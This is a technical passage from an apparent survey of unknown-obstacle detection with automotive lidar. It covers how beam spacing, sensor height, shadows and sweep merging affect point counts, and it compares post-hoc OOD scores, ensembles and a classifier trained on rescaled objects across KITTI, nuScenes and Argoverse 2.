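The best of them works to about 20 metres, the distance in which a vehicle can stop from 38 km/h. This limit isn't visible in its overall figure of 27.53%. Random scores would give an average precision equal to the share of anomalous points, about 0.08% of the scored points in STU, so the results beyond 40 metres may be no better than guessing.

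Sparsity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Between 15 and 25 metres, an object loses about two thirds of its points, but the best method's average precision falls to an eighth of its value. Some of that fall could come from the metric, because average precision also falls when anomalous points become rarer. Neither supplement gives the share of anomalous points in each distance band. But the five-point rule removes the smallest distant objects from the test, so those left at 40 to 50 metres must be fairly large.

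Nekrasov and colleagues report that a typical anomaly in STU averages fewer than 50 points over its sequence and has fewer than 300 at its closest. They also split the sequences into three groups by the largest number of points on an object per metre of its height. The ensemble's average precision was 14.35% in the group with the most points per metre, 4.30% in the middle group and 2.50% in the lowest.

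Distance and sparse scans also make detectors miss known objects. Cui and colleagues trained two detectors separately for each of their roadside sensors. With a 16-beam sensor, CenterPoint found 89% of cars within 20 metres but only 17% between 20 and 40 metres. SECOND, an older detector, fell from 85% to 5%. With 128 beams, CenterPoint still found 99% of cars at 60 to 80 metres. The comparison favours the sparse sensors because the team had already discarded every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target, which left no frames beyond 40 metres for the 16-beam sensor.

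### Where the beams point

The square law assumes evenly spaced beams, which many expensive sensors don't have. Cui and colleagues compared an 80-beam and a 128-beam model and got nearly the same number of points on a car at every distance. Both models have 77 beams below the horizon, at almost identical angles. The 128-beam model's 48 extra beams all point upward, where there are no road users.

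A lidar beam is "effective" for an object if its vertical angle falls within the object. One 80-beam sensor with unevenly spaced beams has 43 effective beams for a car at 20 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 10 at 80 metres. If the same 80 beams were evenly spaced over the same range of angles, it would have 14, 7 and 4.

The gain comes from a band just below the horizon, where 50 beams cover five degrees. For a sensor mounted at 1.8 metres, a 0.3-metre box 50 metres away lies inside this band and is hit by about three beams. An evenly spaced 128-beam sensor would hit it with one. At 10 metres the box lies below the band, where only 27 beams cover some 20 degrees, so it may be hit by no more beams than at 50 metres. Two sensors with the same number of beams can therefore differ severalfold in how well they show debris, and the beam counts in dataset tables do not show this difference.

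### Sensor height and shadows

A dense band of beams helps only while the object is inside it. Cui and colleagues recorded the same car from 8 metres away with the sensor mounted at 1.5 metres and then at 2.5 metres. The 128-beam sensor put 5,911 points on the car from the lower position and 507 from the higher one. At a similar distance, its number of effective beams fell from 72 to 7, while that of an evenly spaced 32-beam sensor fell only from 12 to 9. Far from the sensor, height made almost no difference. The two heights are close to those of sensors on cars and vans, so a fleet with both could record nearby cars with a tenfold difference in point count.

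Height also changes what an object hides. A beam that just clears the top of an object of height h at distance d continues downward and meets the road farther on. For a sensor at height H, similar triangles give the length of the hidden stretch as

s = d × h / (H − h).

An object 0.3 metres tall and 30 metres away hides 6.0 metres of road behind it from a sensor mounted at 1.8 metres. Raising the sensor to 2.5 metres reduces the hidden stretch to 4.1 metres. Taller objects hide far more. A car 1.5 metres tall and 20 metres ahead hides 100 metres of road from the lower sensor and 30 metres from the higher one. A ladder lying in the hidden stretch returns no points until the car moves.

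Cui and colleagues measured a 10.0-metre shadow behind a car with the sensor on the lower bracket and a 4.6-metre shadow with it on the higher one. The formula also predicts a shorter shadow from the higher bracket, but it cannot reproduce the 10.0-metre value, because a car is about as tall as the lower bracket and the predicted shadow becomes extremely long. When the car passed behind a parked vehicle, it lost a median of 78% of its points with the 128-beam sensor and 90% with the 32-beam sensor across the frames in which it was partly hidden.

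A shadow adds little evidence of a small obstacle beyond the returns from the obstacle itself, because the beams missing from the road behind the object are the same ones that struck it. With a 32-beam sensor, fewer than half the scans would have a beam on the 0.3-metre box at 30 metres, and only those scans would have a gap in the road behind it. The shadow is most informative when the object absorbs the pulse or reflects it away, since a very dark or mirror-like surface can leave a gap with no points in front of it.

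A higher sensor also has a larger blind area on the ground around it. The radius of this area is the sensor height divided by the tangent of the steepest beam angle. For the 128-beam sensor in the roadside study, this is 3.2 metres at the lower height and 5.4 metres at the higher one. An obstacle that appeared in the scan as the vehicle approached can therefore disappear from it just before contact.

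### Intensity

The fourth number attached to each point, its intensity, varies between sensors even more than the positions do. Some sensors correct for the weakening of the echo with distance and output an estimate of the surface's reflectivity, while others output the raw echo strength. Manufacturers also use different numerical ranges. If a network is trained on data in which road paint reads 0.4, nothing in that data links the value to the 100 that another sensor would report for the same paint.

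Huang and colleagues matched the overall distribution of values for their inserted objects. This makes the values comparable on average but does not restore the pattern on a particular object, such as a bright reflective strip on a dark bag.

A scan's average intensity also matters, because Mosco and colleagues match their inserted objects to it. Average intensity is low in their versions of nuScenes and SemanticPOSS, and they found the inserted objects harder to distinguish from the background there than in SemanticKITTI. The same chair model is therefore easier or harder to detect depending on how the dataset records intensity.

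### Merging sweeps

Combining several sweeps can compensate for a sparse sensor. The software uses the vehicle's motion to align the points of earlier sweeps with the sensor's current position, and usually adds each point's age as a fifth number. Detectors trained on nuScenes commonly merge ten sweeps. If the sensor turns 20 times a second, the oldest sweep is 0.45 seconds old.

For a stationary object, this can mean ten times as many points. The 0.3-metre box at 50 metres would go from an average of 0.25 points to 2.5, still below STU's five-point limit, and at 92 metres it would have fewer than one. The gain also depends on the vehicle moving, because when it stands still, the beams retrace the same lines and the gaps between them stay empty.

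Moving objects smear when a point cloud combines several turns of the sensor. Over 0.45 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 m/s leaves a trail of points 0.7 metres long, and a car at 50 km/h leaves one of 6.3 metres. Soum-Fontez and colleagues cite these trails as another reason for preferring Argoverse 2 to nuScenes. Cui and colleagues found no sign of stretching within a single turn, where the points on a car spanned about 88% of the length of its box at 10, 30 and 50 km/h.

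Smearing complicates OOD detection because it changes the shape of the cluster being scored. A running dog and a sitting dog produce different clusters, as do a sprinting pedestrian and a walking one. A high OOD score could therefore come from a known object moving unusually. The point-level benchmarks do not test this, since Nekrasov and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both evaluated their methods on single scans.

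### Moving a detector to another sensor, mounting or region

All these differences arise at once when a team moves a trained detector to a new vehicle. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes severe accuracy losses when a detector optimised for one sensor setup runs on data from another. According to the paper, earlier research on adapting detectors concentrated on changes in geography and environment and largely overlooked the sensor setup. The paper describes using a separate model for each setup as acceptable for robots that work in fixed surroundings.

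One track of a 2025 competition, described in *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), tested whether detectors work with unfamiliar lidar placements without retraining. The paper lists altered sparsity and new blind spots among the difficulties, and notes that small errors in a sensor's recorded position shift every box in a consistent direction. According to *GBlobs* (2025), an entry that relies on local geometry, the organisers simulated the data in CARLA. They used four placements for training and validation and six others for the final test, whose sensor positions they kept secret. Simulation let them isolate the effect of mounting by changing only the placement. The track measures how well detectors find objects, but it does not test whether an OOD score stays reliable.

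STU offers a less controlled test on real scans. Nekrasov and colleagues trained Mask4Former-3D, a network that labels points and groups them into objects, on the 64-beam scans of SemanticKITTI. Its panoptic quality, which multiplies a score for finding the right objects and regions by a score for covering their points accurately, was 61.9 on SemanticKITTI and 42.8 on ordinary scenes from STU's vehicle. The score on those scenes rose to 52.7 after they added training data from that vehicle's sensor setup.

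The gain of 9.9 points cannot be attributed to the sensor alone, because the added data also exposed the network to the test region. SemanticKITTI was recorded in Germany, while the added data come largely from the Australian countryside, plus a sequence from streets much like those in the test. The scores for single classes also suggest that the sensor does not explain the whole gain. Cars improved only from 78.5 to 81.0, although a change in point density should affect them as much as any other class. Tree trunks rose from 0 to 29.3 and bicycles from 10.6 to 47.7, while pavements fell from 42.0 to 17.7. All these figures come from a single evaluation sequence, so one unusual street could account for several of them.

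The two groups that have worked most with STU disagree about how much it differs from the training data. Nekrasov and colleagues take their result as a sign that the gap is small. Mosco and colleagues call the gap severe and blame the sensor's resolution. They trained an ordinary segmentation network on SemanticKITTI. Its mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and labelled points averaged over the known classes, was 65.0% on their modified SemanticKITTI scans and 36.8% on STU. These numbers fit a severe gap better than a small one, but they do not show that resolution is the cause.

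Scores on DriveOSS vary widely between sets of scenes even though the lidar model stays the same. Yan and colleagues used one lidar model for all their recordings and added training data from the same model. The network by Mosco and colleagues scored 58.4% on known classes in the ordinary validation scenes and 41.0% in the anomaly test scenes, which come from other places. Mask4Former-3D dropped from 35.0% to 31.1%, but it reached 45.7% in the anomaly validation scenes, which are also from other places. The mix of streets and weather evidently has a large effect on scores, and a comparison between two datasets with different sensors includes that effect too.

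### Whether the score responds to the object or the sensor

When a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar point pattern, the network's input also differs from its training data. An out-of-distribution score that responds to the point pattern would therefore flag every car after a change of sensor, as well as distant pedestrians. Mosco and colleagues list sparse distant points among the sources of false positives in segmentation networks.

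There is some direct evidence that the sensor affects the score. Part of the score that Mosco and colleagues use starts to treat a point as anomalous when the length of its feature vector falls below a cut-off. They had to tune this cut-off for STU and suggest that differences in sensor resolution change the lengths. Average precision on the validation set was 18.9% with a cut-off of 1, 26.9% with 2 and 27.5% with 5, so the method is not very sensitive to the cut-off once it is high enough. But choosing it required scans from the new sensor with labelled anomalies, which a team with a new vehicle would not normally have.

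Huang and colleagues inserted objects into KITTI scans, including some recorded by Waymo's lidar. If scores mainly reflected the foreign sensor, the Waymo objects should have been easy to flag. For a method based on distance from the features of known classes, AUROC was 88% on the Waymo objects and 72% on KITTI background that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians. With the plain softmax score, AUROC was 83% on both groups and 96% on a second group of KITTI objects. The groups contain different kinds of object, so the comparison cannot establish whether the scores mainly reflected the sensor.

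Beam count does not predict the results either. In tests by Mosco and colleagues, with one inserted object per affected scan, an ensemble of networks had an average precision of 18.3% on 32-beam nuScenes and 6.2% on 64-beam SemanticKITTI. Their own network did worse on nuScenes (6.8%) than on SemanticKITTI (10.6%). They attribute its weakness on nuScenes to the low resolution, but the ensemble had the same low-resolution data and did better on it than on SemanticKITTI.

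A cleaner experiment would hold the objects fixed and change only the sensor. The recordings of Cui and colleagues would allow this, because the same cars and bicycles repeat the same runs past four different lidars. They contain no unknown objects, but the experiment doesn't require any. If the OOD score of the same car changed between lidars, at the same distance and on the same road, the sensor would have to be the cause.

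## Scoring the boxes of an existing detector

The OOD scores that take the least computation use numbers that a trained detector already produces for every box. Calculating them doesn't change the detector's weights, so it detects known objects as well as before, and the simplest scores take one line of arithmetic. Researchers developed most of these scores for image classifiers. On lidar boxes, some do clearly better than the detector's own confidence and others do worse, and one method ranked first in one study and last in another.

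### Scores computed from the logits

Let z₁ to z_K be a box's logits, one per known class, and p₁ to p_K the softmax probabilities. The table lists five scores, with their values for two invented boxes from a three-class detector. Each score is written so that a higher value means a more unusual box.

| Score | Formula | Logits (2, 0, 0) | Logits (6, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − max p_k | 0.213 | 0.213 |
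| ODIN, temperature T = 1,000 | 1 − max p_k, with every logit divided by T | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| MaxLogit | −max z_k | −2 | −6 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_k) | −2.24 | −6.24 |

(ODIN and entropy agree to three decimals here by coincidence.)

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the usual baseline. The idea is that a known object should fit its own class much better than any other, while an unknown object should fit several classes about equally badly. Both boxes in the table have an MSP of 0.787, even though the second box's logits are four higher for every class.

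MaxLogit and energy use the overall level of the logits. Training pushes logits up for the features of known classes, so an unfamiliar object should activate the network only weakly. The box with logits (2, 0, 0) is therefore more unusual by either score. Energy is a smoothed version of MaxLogit: every class contributes to the sum, but the largest logit dominates.

ODIN modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature, and it shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, on the theory that known inputs respond more strongly to the shift. Kösel and colleagues used a temperature of 1,000 and left out the shift. At such a high temperature, the top probability is very nearly

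(1/K) × (1 + (max z − mean z)/T),

so the score simply ranks boxes by the lead of the top logit over the average logit. This can reverse the order that MSP gives. Logits of (3, 1, 1) have a maximum softmax probability of 0.787 and a lead of 1.33, while (3, 2, −6) has 0.731 and 3.33. MSP makes the second box more suspicious because two classes are close, and ODIN makes the first more suspicious because no class is firmly ruled out. With ten classes, all the probabilities lie close to 0.1 and differ only in the third or fourth decimal, so it is safer to compute the lead directly.

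Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the K classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when every class has the same share.

### Entropy and mutual information from repeated passes

A single set of probabilities cannot show why a box is uncertain. *LiDAR-MIMO* (Pitropov, Huang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the network's parameters. When a pedestrian has only three lidar points on him, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training would not reduce it much. An object unlike anything in the training set should produce epistemic uncertainty.

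Monte Carlo dropout tries to measure the two separately. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes the network give a slightly different answer each time it processes the same scan. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the predictive entropy. The average of the entropies from the individual passes is the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two is the mutual information:

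mutual information = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

Suppose two passes both score a box as 50% pedestrian and 50% cyclist. The predictive entropy is 0.69, the aleatoric part is also 0.69, and the mutual information is zero. If one pass instead gives 95% pedestrian and the other 95% cyclist, the average is still an even split, so the predictive entropy remains 0.69. But each pass has an entropy of only 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.49. In theory, mutual information is a better warning of an unknown object than predictive entropy, because it rises only when the passes' predictions differ.

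### Taking one feature vector per box

The logits reduce everything the network has computed about a box to a few numbers. Other scores use the bird's-eye-view feature map, which covers the whole scan, so they need a rule for selecting the part that belongs to each box.

In PointPillars, every final box begins as an anchor at one cell. Huang and colleagues traced each box back to its anchor and read the vector at that cell. To collect examples of known objects, they took the vectors at the cells of all anchors that had been matched to a labelled object during training. A car that matched anchors in several cells supplied several vectors, which they treated as independent examples. They also tried three earlier layers of the network, enlarging the coarser grids by copying the nearest cell.

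CenterPoint has no anchors, and the centre of a box usually falls between cell centres. Kösel and colleagues therefore interpolated between the vectors of the four surrounding cells. If the box centre lies a quarter of the way along one axis and halfway along the other, the four vectors get weights of 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. The result is a vector of 512 numbers.

### Distances and densities in feature space

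Each box has one vector f. Huang and colleagues adapted three methods for testing whether f lies among the vectors of known objects.

The Mahalanobis distance summarises each known class by its mean vector μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k. The score is the smallest value over the classes of

d_k = √[(f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (f − μ_k)].

The covariance matrix rescales each direction by how much the class varies along it. If cars have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 3 in another, a deviation of 3 counts as a distance of 3 in the first and 1 in the second. The method assumes each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud.

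A one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) does not make that assumption. It learns a boundary around the training vectors, and the score depends on which side of the boundary f falls and how far away it is. Huang and colleagues trained one OC-SVM per class and set it to leave about 1% of the training vectors outside the boundary. They also set γ, which controls how fast the similarity between two vectors falls with distance, to 2. With the usual kernel, exp(−γ‖f − f′‖²), two vectors a distance of 2 apart then have a similarity of 0.0003. If known vectors typically lie farther apart than that, almost every object looks isolated, so the method depends heavily on the scale of the features.

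A normalizing flow estimates a full probability density. It learns a reversible transformation from f to a vector u whose numbers follow independent standard normal distributions. The density then follows from

log p(f) = log N(u) + log |det ∂u/∂f|,

where N is the standard normal density and the last term corrects for the stretching or squeezing of space along the way. The OOD score is −log p(f). Both groups used a design called RealNVP, which makes the correction easy to compute. Each layer leaves half of the vector unchanged and uses it to calculate a scale and a shift for the other half. The stretching is then just the product of the scales, and running the steps backwards undoes the layer. Later layers swap the halves.

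### Results on KITTI with inserted objects

Huang and colleagues compared seven scores on a PointPillars detector trained on KITTI, using the unknown objects they pasted into validation scans. They repeated the procedure three times, from generating the data to training the models, and the table gives the average AUROC in percent. "Ignored" means objects that the KITTI benchmark leaves out, and "mistaken" means KITTI background that the detector mistook for pedestrians.

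| Score | All objects | CARLA | Ignored | Mistaken | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 90.28 | 93.63 | 85.81 | 91.71 | 85.44 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.95 | 96.04 | 95.58 | 82.84 | 83.18 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.77 | 88.34 | 86.25 | 72.48 | 88.30 |
| Predictive entropy | 83.49 | 85.34 | 78.65 | 86.92 | 80.64 |
| Aleatoric entropy | 83.09 | 85.30 | 78.24 | 86.76 | 80.01 |
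| One-class SVM | 65.44 | 66.49 | 66.95 | 63.22 | 64.74 |
| Mutual information | 60.48 | 45.04 | 52.09 | 70.62 | 67.53 |

Flows led softmax overall by 0.33 points, less than the spread between repetitions, so the two effectively tied. But flows led by 9 points on the mistaken background and trailed by 10 on the ignored objects, so the overall ranking depends on how many objects each source contributed.

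The way the team chose the objects partly explains this reversal. The mistaken background was in the collection because the detector had already classified it as pedestrians, and classifiers tend to give a high softmax probability to objects they misclassify, which puts softmax at a disadvantage. It is less clear why flows did badly on the ignored objects. Huang and colleagues observed that flows worked better on groups with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, but this describes the pattern without explaining it. They suggest combining methods but did not test this.

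Mutual information did worst, although it is supposed to be the purest measure of unfamiliarity. Its AUROC on the CARLA objects was below 50%, so predictions tended to vary less between dropout passes for a simulated object than for a real car or pedestrian. One likely reason is that the errors are systematic. Several detectors made the same mistakes on the same inserted objects, and if separately trained networks give the same wrong answer, copies of one network with some units switched off probably will too. The dropout layers were also late in the network, after each upsampling block, so all the passes shared their early features.

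Flows and the Mahalanobis distance both worked best on the final backbone feature map. For the Mahalanobis distance, this layer beat the logits by a large margin, contrary to what earlier work on images had proposed. Huang and colleagues reported each feature-based method at the layer that gave the best OOD results, so the comparison somewhat favors these methods over softmax, which involved no choice of layer.

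### Softmax on a detector trained with sigmoids

For the KITTI experiment, Huang and colleagues changed the output of PointPillars from sigmoids to softmax before training, and found that the modified detector detected objects about as well as the original. Pitropov and colleagues made the same change because some of their evaluation measures require probabilities that add up to one. A team with an ordinary sigmoid detector would have to retrain it to get the same softmax score.

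The alternative is to apply softmax to logits that the network learned through separate sigmoids. On nuScenes, CenterPoint also has several output heads, each with heatmaps for a few similar classes, such as motorcycles and bicycles in one head and pedestrians and traffic cones in another. Kösel and colleagues joined the heatmaps of all the heads, took the values before the sigmoid, and read all ten logits at the location of each box, although training had never combined these logits in a single softmax.

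In theory, CenterPoint's sigmoid training should favour MaxLogit and energy. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the training loss of a softmax classifier, so the loss doesn't directly fix the logits' absolute level. Sigmoid training does fix it, because a logit of zero means a probability of one half. The absolute level of CenterPoint's logits should therefore be more meaningful than that of an image classifier trained with softmax.

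### Results on nuScenes and Argoverse 2

The measurements show the opposite. The table combines results from three papers. Kösel and colleagues tested a voxel version of CenterPoint on the nuScenes OOD benchmark, and *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) later tested a pillar version. Soum-Fontez and colleagues reported results on Argoverse 2. Each cell gives the percentage of unknown objects missed when 95% of known objects are accepted, then the AUROC in percent. Random scores would give 95 and 50.

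| Score | nuScenes, voxels | nuScenes, pillars | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 44.60 / 88.87 | 45.99 / 90.44 | not tested |
| ODIN | 48.63 / 87.82 | 56.46 / 88.84 | 61.6 / 85.9 |
| MaxLogit | 55.85 / 85.89 | 66.90 / 85.64 | 86.5 / 76.6 |
| Detector's own confidence | 63.00 / 85.10 | 70.48 / 85.21 | 86.5 / 76.6 |
| Energy | 73.80 / 82.15 | 89.17 / 78.76 | 94.6 / 65.8 |
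| Monte Carlo dropout | not tested | not tested | 69.7 / 75.4 |
| Normalizing flow | 85.88 / 66.98 | not tested | not tested |

Softmax did best of these scores on both versions of CenterPoint. Energy did worst of the logit scores on all three detectors, and on Argoverse 2 its missed-unknown rate was almost the same as that of random scores. It also did worse than the confidence the detector already outputs for each box.

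The formulas suggest why. The log-sum-exp in the energy score equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability:

log Σ exp(z_k) = max z − log(max p).

For a given top logit, a more ambiguous box therefore has a larger log-sum-exp and scores as more familiar. If ambiguity is the main sign of an unknown object, this makes energy rank unknown objects as more familiar than known ones. Suppose a faint but unmistakable car has a logit of 1 for "car" and −6 for the nine other classes, while a stroller has 0.5 for "pedestrian", 0.4 for "bicycle" and −4 for the other eight. The maximum softmax probabilities, 0.99 and 0.50, separate the two clearly. The largest logits, 1 and 0.5, also rank the stroller as more unusual, but by a smaller margin. The log-sum-exp values are 1.01 and 1.19, so energy ranks the car as more unusual.

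The invented numbers match a real failure, the stroller that CenterPoint boxed as a bicycle and several pedestrians. They also match the order of the results, in which scores based on how clearly one class leads the others did better than scores based on overall activation. Overall activation is probably a weak signal here for two further reasons. The detector's own selection has already removed the objects with the weakest activation, and many known objects have low logits because they are far away or partly hidden. None of the three studies tested these explanations directly.

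The ranking may not hold for logits trained differently. *ALOOD* also introduces a trained OOD method whose logits are similarities between a box's features and short text descriptions of the classes. Kösel and colleagues found that, on those logits, MaxLogit separated known objects from unknown ones better than softmax or energy.

MaxLogit and the detector's own confidence have identical AUROC and missed-unknown rates on Argoverse 2. This is expected if one head covers all the classes, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the logits. The two scores give different results on nuScenes, presumably because the confidence comes from the head that predicted the box, while MaxLogit takes the largest logit from any head at that location.

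Monte Carlo dropout did better on Argoverse 2 than mutual information had on KITTI. Its AUROC was about a point below MaxLogit's, but its missed-unknown rate at the usual threshold was 17 percentage points lower. The two measures can therefore favour different methods, and the missed-unknown rate is the better basis for choosing a method if a team plans to accept 95% of known objects.

The columns for different datasets are not directly comparable, partly because the objects differ and partly because the evaluation settings do. Soum-Fontez and colleagues counted a box as matching a labelled object if their centres were within 2 metres, while Kösel and colleagues required 0.5 metres. When Soum-Fontez and colleagues varied the matching distance and the minimum confidence for their own trained method, its AUROC ranged from 84.9% to 93.6%. The lowest value came from settings under which 38.9%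 of the unknown objects had a matching box. The highest came from stricter settings, which raised the score by leaving out all but 7.6% of the unknown objects.

### Why flows fell from first to last

Normalizing flows had an AUROC of 90% on KITTI and 67% on nuScenes. The two experiments used different detectors, datasets, unknown objects and training, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the difference.

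The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the flow's poor result, since Kösel and colleagues took features from the layer that corresponds to the best one in the KITTI study. A small classifier trained on the same kind of 512-number vector, using resized known objects as stand-ins for unknown ones, reached an AUROC of 88.6%. The vectors therefore evidently contained whatever distinguishes a stroller from a pedestrian, but the flow failed to detect it.

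Unstable training accounts for part of the fall. The flow's AUROC had a standard deviation of 13.4 points over five runs that differed only in random seed. A run one standard deviation above the average would reach about 80%, still below the 85% of the detector's own confidence, so better tuning would have to do more than remove the bad runs to close the gap.

The known objects were also harder to model, with ten classes instead of three. When a flow is fitted to all of them, the density it assigns to an object depends on how common its class is as well as on what it looks like. Cars make up 39% of the known objects in the nuScenes validation set and bicycles 1%. If the training data are similar, an ordinary bicycle will have a lower density than an ordinary car, other things being equal. Huang and colleagues balanced the classes by resampling when they evaluated their methods, which would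 have reduced the effect of class frequency on the KITTI result.

The pasted objects lacked shadows, which Kösel and colleagues criticised, and this may have made them too easy for a density model to flag. Flows did very well even on objects cut from KITTI, so a different sensor can't fully explain their results, but those objects lacked shadows too. Softmax had an AUROC of about 90% on KITTI and 89% on nuScenes, so if pasting makes objects easier to flag, it seems to help methods that use feature densities more than those that use logits.

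A fairly small experiment would narrow this down by fitting the same flow to CenterPoint features on KITTI and testing it on both the pasted objects and real unlisted ones. Changing the features is another option. Nguyen, one of Huang's colleagues, reported in a thesis that training the detector with an added contrastive loss improved both detection and OOD scores. Such a loss usually pulls together the features of objects in the same class and pushes different classes apart. Adding this loss requires retraining the detector, so the method is no longer post-hoc.

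### Ensembles and evidential uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Dropout only imitates such a group, and predictions vary more between ensemble members than between dropout passes. An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs and five times the computation of a single network on each scan.

An ensemble also needs a way to match boxes from different members that belong to the same object. Pitropov and colleagues keep a group of overlapping boxes only if more than half of the members contributed one, then average the boxes. They take the heading from the most confident box instead, because two members may predict opposite headings for the same car, and averaging 0 and 180 degrees would turn the car sideways across the road.

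The majority rule is poorly suited to OOD detection. If only one of four members boxes an unknown object, the rule deletes that box before it is scored, even though the ensemble is meant to reveal such strong disagreement.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used such a rule with ensembles of four PointPillars networks, requiring boxes from at least three. They computed two scores for each merged car box. The spatial score is one minus the average overlap between pairs of member boxes, measured as shared volume divided by combined volume. The existence score is one minus the average confidence of all four members, where a member that drew no box counts as zero. For example, if three members box an object with confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their boxes overlap by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the three possible pairs, the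 spatial score is 0.30 and the existence score is 1 − 2.1/4, or about 0.48.

Their AUROC measures how well a score separates wrong boxes from correct ones, not unknown objects from known ones. A badly placed box around an ordinary car counts as wrong. The spatial score reached 91.5% for nearby boxes and 84.5% for distant ones on KITTI, and 72.9% and 65.5% on nuScenes. The existence score barely changed between clear weather (84.4%) and rain (85.6%).

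A threshold chosen on one dataset can fail on another even when the AUROC there is high. The spatial score separated wrong boxes from correct ones better on KITTI (90.5% AUROC) than on nuScenes (74.9%). But its values were also lower on KITTI, with a median of 0.12 for correct boxes, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. When Patel and Jung applied a threshold chosen on nuScenes to the KITTI detector, it let through about 25% of the wrong boxes, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

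Several groups have tried to get similar information more cheaply. Pitropov and colleagues trained a single network with several output heads, each of which learns from a different scan. In use, the network processes one scan, copies its feature map once per head and compares the heads' answers. It can run twice as fast as dropout or an ensemble with comparable uncertainty estimates. Their networks also predict a variance for each box parameter, using the loss

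½ exp(−λ)(y − u)² + ½λ,

where y is the true value, u is the prediction and λ is the logarithm of the variance. The loss is smallest when the variance equals the squared error the network should expect, so the network learns to predict a large variance where its boxes are usually inaccurate. This describes noise in familiar data and gives no guarantee for unfamiliar objects.

*Laplace Approximation Based Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in 3D Object Detection* (2023) uses a Laplace approximation to estimate a detector's uncertainty. The approximation treats the trained weights as the centre of a normal distribution whose width depends on how sharply the training loss rises around them. On KITTI, this method gave better uncertainty estimates than dropout or ensembles.

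The method in *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning* (Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) needs only one pass. It replaces the heatmap output with two numbers per cell and class, α for evidence that an object of the class is there and β for evidence against it. Both are at least 1. The probability is α/(α + β) and the uncertainty is 1/(α + β). For example, α = β = 1 means there is no evidence either way, while α = β = 50 means there is plenty of conflicting evidence. An ordinary heatmap would show a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but here the uncertainty is 0.5 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

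Durasov and colleagues report average gains over other uncertainty methods of 8% at recognising unusual scenes, 7% at recognising badly placed boxes and 5% at locating missed objects. None of these tasks tests whether a method can flag a well-placed box around an unknown object. The rest of this work has the same gap, as it mostly measures calibration or wrong boxes. The direct tests on unknown objects are those of mutual information on KITTI and dropout on Argoverse 2, and neither justifies the extra computation of repeated passes.

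### Choosing a first baseline

The maximum softmax probability is the sensible starting point. It had an AUROC between 88% and 91% on three detectors and two datasets, and it needs no training data or tuning. On CenterPoint, the softmax has to be taken over the logits from all the heads, before the sigmoid. The top logit minus the mean logit, which is ODIN without its input perturbation, adds almost no computation. It was the best untrained score on Argoverse 2, though that comparison did not include softmax. The detector's own confidence should be the baseline for any other score, and energy did not beat it in any of these tests.

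Among the feature-based scores, the Mahalanobis distance is easier to try than a flow because it needs only means and covariances and produces the same scores every time. It was weaker than softmax overall on KITTI but better on the Waymo vehicles, so it may catch some objects that softmax misses. A team that prefers a flow should train it with several seeds and check how much the results vary before trusting any one of them.

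If the software stores the logits and feature vector of every box during one run over the test scans, the team can compute all the single-pass scores without running the detector again. The team should compare the scores separately for each kind of unknown object, and choose between them using different objects from those in the final test. On nuScenes, a softmax threshold that wrongly flags 5% of known objects still accepts about 45% of the unknown objects that received a box.

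## Training an added classifier to recognise unknown objects

An added classifier is a small network that takes what a frozen detector has computed about a box and outputs one number, high for unknown objects and low for known ones. Unlike scores computed from the detector's logits or features, it usually requires examples of unknown objects. Training it takes little time, but a dataset labelled with ten classes contains no labelled unknowns to train it on. The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of labelled unknowns.

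### Rescaling known objects

Kösel and colleagues made their substitutes by squashing and stretching known objects. They adapted the idea from REAL, a 2022 method by Cen and colleagues that labels individual lidar points. They started from the voxel version of CenterPoint with its weights frozen, and trained the added classifier as follows:

1. In each scan, the program sets aside objects with fewer than five points and picks half of the others at random.
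2. It multiplies the length, width and height of each picked object by three separate random factors. Each factor has an 80% chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.5 and a 20% chance of lying between 1.5 and 3. The gap around 1 keeps a distorted car from passing for a slightly smaller or larger car.
3. The frozen detector processes the altered scan, and the program reads the 512-number feature vector at the centre of every labelled box, rescaled or not.
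4. One linear layer turns the box's seven numbers into 64. Another turns the ten logits and the class (ten digits with a single 1) into a further 64. Joined to the feature vector, they make 640 numbers.
5. A three-layer network reduces these to one number between 0 and 1, roughly halving their count at each layer before the output. The target is 1 for a rescaled object and 0 for an untouched one.

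A car 4.6 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.7 high, rescaled by factors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, becomes an object 1.4 metres long, 0.8 wide and 0.9 high, about the size of a shopping trolley. Each dimension has an 80% chance of shrinking, so about half of the rescaled objects (0.8³, or 51%) shrink in all three dimensions and fewer than 1% grow in all three. The rest shrink in some dimensions and grow in others. Kösel and colleagues wanted the rescaled objects to keep some of the geometry of real road users so that they would not resemble buildings and other fixed structures.

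The classifier trains on the labelled boxes because the detector misses most of the distorted objects. In use, it gets the detector's boxes, which are less accurate than any it trained on. If a squashed truck keeps the class "truck" during training, the classifier may also learn to flag objects whose size doesn't fit their class, such as a truck 2 metres long. The detector should rarely output such a pairing, because it predicts class and size together.

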